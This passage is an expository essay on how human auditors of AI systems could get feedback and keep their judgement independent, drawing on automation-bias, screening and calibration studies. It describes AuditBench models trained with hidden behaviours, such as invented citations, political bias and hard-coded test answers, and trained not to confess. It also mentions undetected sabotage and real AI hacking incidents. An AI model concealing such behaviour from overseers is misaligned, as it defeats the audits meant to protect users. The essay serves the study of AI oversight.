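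Reluctance also depends on what auditors believe about the tool. *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies Business, 2025) describes a study by Ulla and Commerford in which experienced auditors assessed the value of a patent. When the value was highly uncertain, and so hardest to check, they relied more on an algorithm that learned from new information than on a fixed one, even though a learning algorithm is harder to inspect. The difference was much smaller when the value was less uncertain.

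Some of the caution may come from misjudging how clients respond to AI evidence, and auditors who never press the point would not discover the mistake. In the bank experiment, participants thought managers would be harder to persuade with AI evidence than with a specialist's, although this belief did not explain the main result. In a study reported by the Wisconsin School of Business, managers whose companies used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from an AI system. Managers at other companies trusted AI almost as much as they trusted a person.

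### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

Radiologists made the opposite mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to each rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI system. The first ten supplied ratings were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

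| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, very experienced readers rated more than twice as many images correctly as inexperienced readers, but they still got more than half wrong. By a rough calculation, inexperienced readers rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly and very experienced readers about 71%, while copying the AI every time would have given 70%. Very experienced readers also disagreed with the AI on nearly a fifth of the images it rated correctly, so deference to the AI does not explain all their errors.

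The experiment had no group that read the images without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images may just have been hard. The tool was also wrong on 30% of the later images, after ten correct ratings in a row had given readers good reason to trust it.

In a separate experiment, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI passed as clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases less. The diagnosis experiment by von Felten and colleagues could not show whether people rely too much on a tool that raises no flag. These radiologists did rely on it too much, and they seem to have gone wrong partly because they searched less and so had no finding to assess.

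That closely resembles an AI auditor skimming a transcript because the tool has cleared it. Breast screening also resembles pre-deployment review because most cases are harmless and a missed cancer may not be found for a year or more. But radiologists share a rating scale, can settle a suspicious case with a biopsy, and read thousands of images of the same organ. Very experienced radiologists still followed many wrong ratings under those conditions, so experience alone is unlikely to protect AI auditors from doing the same.

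The radiologists relied on AI too much and the financial auditors too little, probably in part because they had different things to weigh. The radiologists saw an image and an answer suggested by a tool that had just been right ten times. The financial auditors faced a confident client with its own evidence, and most had never used such a system. An AI auditor can be in both positions on the same day, first clearing transcripts that a tool has passed and then defending one of the tool's flags to the developer.

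### Detection after the AI is switched off

Regular use of a tool might also weaken the skill people need to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

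The share of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and most of them found fewer adenomas than before.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, quoted by the Science Media Centre in *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that someone with 27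 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

The study's figures give further grounds for doubt. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved alone before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, one might expect examinations with AI to find adenomas in a larger share of patients than the earlier examinations did. A change that affected every examination, such as a change in workload, would explain why they did not. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

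The largest fall was at the centre with the highest starting rate, where the rate dropped about 12 points from 39.7%. If that centre's first three months were unusually good, the next three would probably have been more ordinary anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so it is unclear how much the missed growths mattered.

In a letter responding to the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish deferring to a wrong suggestion from practising a task less because a tool does it reliably. They argue that the second is harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the tool fails. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as generating a hypothesis and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

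This hypothesis is worth taking seriously for AI auditing, because staff who read only flagged transcripts get little practice at finding what a tool has missed. The two jobs also have a similar gap in feedback. A laboratory examines the growths a doctor removes, but nobody reports the ones left behind. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Adenomas turn up in about a quarter of patients, far more often than a serious fault should turn up in a transcript, and these doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations of much the same kind.

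### Inspections in place of outcomes

Financial auditors get feedback from inspections, which partly substitutes for feedback from outcomes. After Enron, Congress created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the files and report what the auditors did wrong. An auditor can therefore learn that an audit was poor even if the client never fails. The inspections give much less feedback on whether the accounts were right than on how the auditor worked.

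Inspectors find problems that would take years to show up in outcomes. According to the working paper on the bank experiment, inspectors have repeatedly found that auditors failed to consider evidence from valuation specialists that contradicted the client. The experiment showed the same weakness, which also occurs when the specialists are human.

It is harder to establish whether inspections improve audits, because nobody can observe audit quality directly. Some countries had kept the American inspectors out, which let the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compare foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those it could not. In 2016 he reported that the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often disclosed serious weaknesses in clients' controls. This suggests that the prospect of inspection changes auditors' behaviour. But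 auditors may issue more warnings to avoid criticism without getting better at telling which clients need one, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

Inspectors also reward what they can see, which is mostly the file. The working paper describes research by Griffith and colleagues, who found that auditors of complex estimates were more comfortable with a checklist approach, in which they verify each component of the client's figure. This approach made them more likely to overlook or explain away conflicting evidence. In the bank experiment, for example, an auditor could check every monthly price change against its index, find no errors and produce an impeccable file, but miss the fault, which was in the index that the bank left out.

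The same could easily happen with AI audits. A reviewer could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework, as the Illinois audit might, without asking which tests the framework lacked. Several of the errors that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed were gaps of this kind. An inspector of financial audits can at least judge a file against many comparable audits and detailed standards refined over decades. For now, an inspector of AI audits would have to decide what a good audit looks like while grading one.

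## Tests of ways to give auditors feedback and keep their judgement independent

Inspectors mostly grade an auditor's paperwork because they seldom know whether the auditor missed a fault. Other remedies address that problem more directly, but researchers have tested most of them on students or online volunteers and hardly any on people who review AI systems.

| Remedy | What exists so far | Tested on human auditors of AI? |
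|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Visual-search experiments, routine use at airports, models with planted faults | Only to measure what auditors catch, not whether feedback improves them |
| Calibration training | Experiments with students and novices | No |
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | Experiments with students and online volunteers | No |
| Checking AI graders against experts | Developers' advice and some agreement figures | Not for its effect on auditors |
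| Dated, scored predictions | One developer's goals for its own work | No, only a proposal |
| Repeat audits | METR's series of reviews | In use, effect unmeasured |
| Incident reports | State laws | No |

### False guns in real luggage

Airports have used seeded cases for years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and when the screener reports the threat, the software immediately reveals that the threat was fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, write that many countries require this system. Managers also use it to monitor staff, and a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must retrain.

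The system suits a job in which real threats are very rare, because people often miss rare things. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. Auditors who read thousands of harmless transcripts may do the same, though nobody has measured it.

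Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection. People searched X-ray images for guns and knives, which were rare, and got no feedback. Partway through, they had a short run in which half the images contained a weapon and they learned after each answer whether they were right. This helped them catch more of the rare weapons, but they also raised more false alarms, which could be a problem in auditing. If 50 of 5,000 transcripts are faulty, a ten-point rise in detection finds five more faults, while a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds about 50 false alarms.

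Becker and colleagues repeated the test with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials, which had no feedback. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in one run or scattered among the others. Both versions raised detection on the ordinary trials by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students took about 8% longer to decide that no T was present. For auditing, scattered cases are better in one respect, because a manager can use them to track an auditor's accuracy over time.

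When students looked for both T and O, seeded cases helped more with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at items resembling the usual seeded target, but did not examine more of each image. If the same happens in auditing, seeding transcripts with password leaks will make auditors better at finding password leaks but do little to help them find kinds of faults that nobody thought to seed.

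### Why the mix of cases matters

Another experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that seeded cases work by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone. Feedback on ordinary cases may do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one but no worse at telling targets from other items. This reluctance was greater in studies that gave feedback after every answer, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there.

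This finding comes from comparing different studies, and the smallest studies showed the largest shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more feedback is always better. An auditor who is promptly told that they were right to judge the last 200 transcripts harmless may become slower to report the next fault. Feedback on seeded cases should counteract this only if many of those cases are faulty.

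Planting many faulty transcripts in a batch may lead staff to overestimate how common real faults are. If they read 248 ordinary transcripts and 81 planted ones, for example, about a quarter of what they read is planted. A developer who wants probability estimates from them would have to tell them how many transcripts it had planted.

Adding a second reader may be a better use of money than inserting known cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. In a laboratory mammogram task in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, pairs missed fewer rare targets than people working alone, although Becker and colleagues note that other research found no gain. A second reader roughly doubles the reading time, but all of that time is spent on real cases. However, inserting known cases can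 reveal how many faults both readers miss, which adding a second reader cannot do.

### How many seeded cases an auditor needs

To estimate a detection rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about this many faulty cases:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Measuring a detection rate near 70% with a margin of 10 points takes 81 planted faults. An auditor who finds 57 of the 81 has a detection rate of somewhere between about 60% and 80%. With 20 planted faults the margin is 20 points, and a margin of 5 points takes 323.

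Comparing two auditors takes more cases, about 290 for each, if a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one who catches 70% of faults and one who catches 80%. Reading 81 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes about 20 hours, which is feasible once or twice a year but is a lot to add to a review that lasts a few weeks. The developer also needs transcripts without faults, to measure false alarms. The faults must vary too, because 81 versions of one fault measure only how well the auditor finds that fault.

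### A supply of models with planted faults

Someone has to make the cases, and *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, could supply many of them. Its researchers trained versions of one open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which gives 56 models. A developer could run these models, collect transcripts, check that the behaviour appears in them, and mix them into an auditor's work. However, the set would contain only 14 kinds of fault, and an auditor who had read the paper would know what they were.

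In the main tests, the investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than a human auditor. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many pieces of text for the tested model to continue. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the tested model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool added more than about two percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group would therefore greatly overestimate its effectiveness.

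The agent sometimes failed even when a tool gave it the right clue. Summaries of earlier test conversations directly described how one model grew more and more enthusiastic as it talked, but the agent misread this as sycophancy. Another tool, which examined a model's internal activity, pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. This strongly suggested that the model cheated on coding tests by writing fixed answers, but the agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and code. In other runs, the agent never used its tool. The summaries lowered the agent's overall success rate to 30.9%, because it followed their leads and questioned the model less.

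A human auditor might use the same clues better, but developers cannot assume so. They could test the auditor and tool together, and record separately whether the tool showed the clue and whether the auditor acted on it. That would make them less likely to blame the wrong one, as players may have done in Parakh and Feigh's naval game.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The most serious objection to seeded cases is that real faults may be harder to find. The *AuditBench* researchers acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant faults changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. METR discounted Anthropic's auditing experiments for a similar reason. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that such experiments do not strongly support claims that an assessment would have caught a dangerous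 model. Both developers and outside evaluators rely on such claims. Anthropic, for example, used one to conclude, with moderate confidence, that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk.

The objection applies more to good scores than to bad ones. If planted faults are easier to find than real ones, an auditor who misses 30% of them will probably miss more than 30% of real faults, so a low score is still useful to the developer. But a perfect score doesn't show that the auditor would catch real faults. Transcripts of real failures, such as the four hacking incidents that Anthropic found in 2026, would be more realistic test cases, but there are few of them and most auditors will have read about them.

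### Training people to state better probabilities

Seeded cases also supply the answers that calibration training needs. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for Calibration* (1980), people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, nearly all of it after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not to others.

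Stone and Opel, whose study of overconfidence is cited earlier, compared this kind of training with teaching people the subject itself, art history. Feedback on performance improved calibration, while teaching improved discrimination. The hypothetical Auditor A therefore needs teaching, and Auditor B needs to see a record of past ratings.

That record takes a while to build. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) says that measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgements. It also cites research in which telling people whether each answer was right did not improve their calibration, although the earlier experiment on stock prices was more encouraging. An auditor could judge 100 seeded transcripts in about 25 hours, but would need many years to judge 100 releases. Calibration training transfers poorly, so practice on transcripts may not improve the calibration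 of the auditor's release verdicts.

The same paper, published in November 2026, tests a method that needs fewer resources. The researchers asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. Participants first judged 100 images and were told the correct answer after each one, then practised while seeing an AI model's output after each judgement, and then judged new images without help. The model was right about 94% of the time in every group, but the researchers varied how they displayed its certainty. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no verdicts.

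Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The calibration error part of the Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in that group and hardly changed in the others. Cells that this group called 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous about 68% of the time at first and 77% afterwards, by a rough calculation from the paper's fitted curves. The group did not clearly improve more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. They seem mostly to have learned to give less extreme probabilities in general.

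This could backfire in auditing. Participants knew that half the images showed cancerous cells, so an answer closer to 50% was also closer to the base rate. If 2% of transcripts are faulty, an auditor who moves every estimate towards 50% will move away from the base rate and greatly overstate the risk of ordinary transcripts. An overcautious display might still help if its estimates stayed close to the true base rate, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment also tested people soon after they had practised with the AI, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

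### Writing down a verdict before seeing the AI's

A simpler measure than training is to have auditors read a transcript and record a verdict before seeing the tool's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment with 199 people. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who like effortful thinking.

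Later experiments show that recording a first verdict is not enough to keep judgement independent. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by von Felten and colleagues always answered before seeing the advice, and many still changed right answers to follow wrong advice. Neither team had a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may have helped somewhat.

Its clearest benefit is a record that a team can use to measure how much auditors rely on the tool. But auditors must do the reading that the tool was supposed to save them, so a team could use it only on a sample of transcripts. An ordinary sample would be inefficient. If an auditor and a tool disagree on 4% of transcripts, a sample of 100 will include only about four disagreements. A team would learn more from a batch that mixes flagged, unflagged and seeded transcripts, with the tool's verdicts hidden.

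Auditors on a team can also apply the rule to each other's views. If each auditor first submits a probability alone, the team and a manager can see how far apart the estimates were.

### Checking the AI graders

Auditors can also find out how far to trust a tool before they rely on it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company advises developers to validate AI graders against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists some of the errors Anthropic describes: AI graders may favour longer answers or models from their own company, or pass an answer containing harmful information because it also includes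 a warning.

For research on users' wellbeing, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends comparing the grader with expert labels, publishing the rate of agreement and reading some transcripts by hand. It also recommends that researchers consider grading with a different model from the one they are testing.

A single agreement rate can mislead when faults are rare. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts are faulty, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 98% of the time. Developers should therefore publish separate agreement rates for the transcripts that experts called faulty and sound. Agreement can also be low. Business Standard reports that in August 2026 Anthropic introduced a test of how well models judge AI safety research proposals, and that the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging a proposal is more a matter of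 taste than deciding whether an agent deleted a file, so graders may do much better on transcripts.

Expert labels are expensive. A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that one to five raters per item are often too few to compare models reliably, and that more than ten are generally needed, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. If ten experts each read 100 transcripts, at 15 minutes a transcript, they would spend 250 hours in total. The study used questions on which people often disagree, such as whether a comment is offensive. It recommends more items and fewer raters if developers want only the majority verdict.

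Expert judgement is also a poor standard for faults that experts cannot see. A grader could agree perfectly with Shenoy and colleagues' auditors and still do little better than chance at spotting sabotage. For subtle faults, developers would do better to validate graders on cases with deliberately planted faults, where the right answer is known in advance.

### Predictions with a date

All these methods work before release. To learn from what happens afterwards, auditors have to make predictions that events can prove wrong, and a verdict of "low risk" is too vague. An auditor could give a 10% chance that the developer will confirm, within six months of release, that the agent sent a user's password to an outside site. Someone would score the prediction when the six months are up. Ten predictions in each of five reports would give an auditor 50 results instead of five, though predictions about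 the same model tend to be right or wrong together.

Auditing has no tested version of this. The nearest practice is a developer making predictions about its own work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027, states "moderate confidence" in meeting it, and records that the company met the goal on 6 October. The goal had a deadline and a stated way to check the result, which most audit verdicts lack. But nobody can score "moderate confidence" because it is not a number, and Anthropic judged its own success.

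Even when an outsider scores them, scored predictions reward auditors for predicting which problems will come to light, and these may be far fewer than the problems that exist. Auditors could reduce this weakness by predicting results that somebody is certain to collect, such as the rate of misbehaviour in a fixed sample of real use. They could also predict how a blocked system would do in further tests, which would give them some feedback on systems that never reach the public.

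### Going back after release

Developers already collect some of the data that such predictions would need. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking models but did not accurately predict how often they would misbehave. An auditor who had seen both sets of figures could correct for this.

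A repeat audit would give auditors those figures. They would return to a model some months after release, examine records of its use, and mark their earlier findings right or wrong. METR is well placed to try this because it has already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The announcement does not commit either organisation to scoring METR's past verdicts.

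Nobody has measured whether repeat audits make auditors more accurate, but continued contact with METR has exposed one error, a gap in Anthropic's July search. Repeat audits take a lot of skilled labour. METR's November review took four researchers 11 weeks. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but those rules do not prevent the friendships Chiodo expects.

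### Incident reports as feedback

State laws will also produce data on outcomes. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and from 1 January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). As in Illinois, the reports go to state officials, so an auditor who cleared the model could use them as feedback only if the developer or the state passed them on.

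The deadlines also do not speed up discovery, and a developer cannot report an incident it does not know about. If a 72-hour rule had covered the January break-in by Opus 4.6, the report would still have come about seven months late.

Incident reports cover only severe failures, so auditors will learn little from them about their own false alarms or about faults that have not yet caused serious harm. The reports would be more useful if each one identified the review that cleared the model and the tests that missed the fault. Auditors could then turn the failure into a seeded case for the next review.
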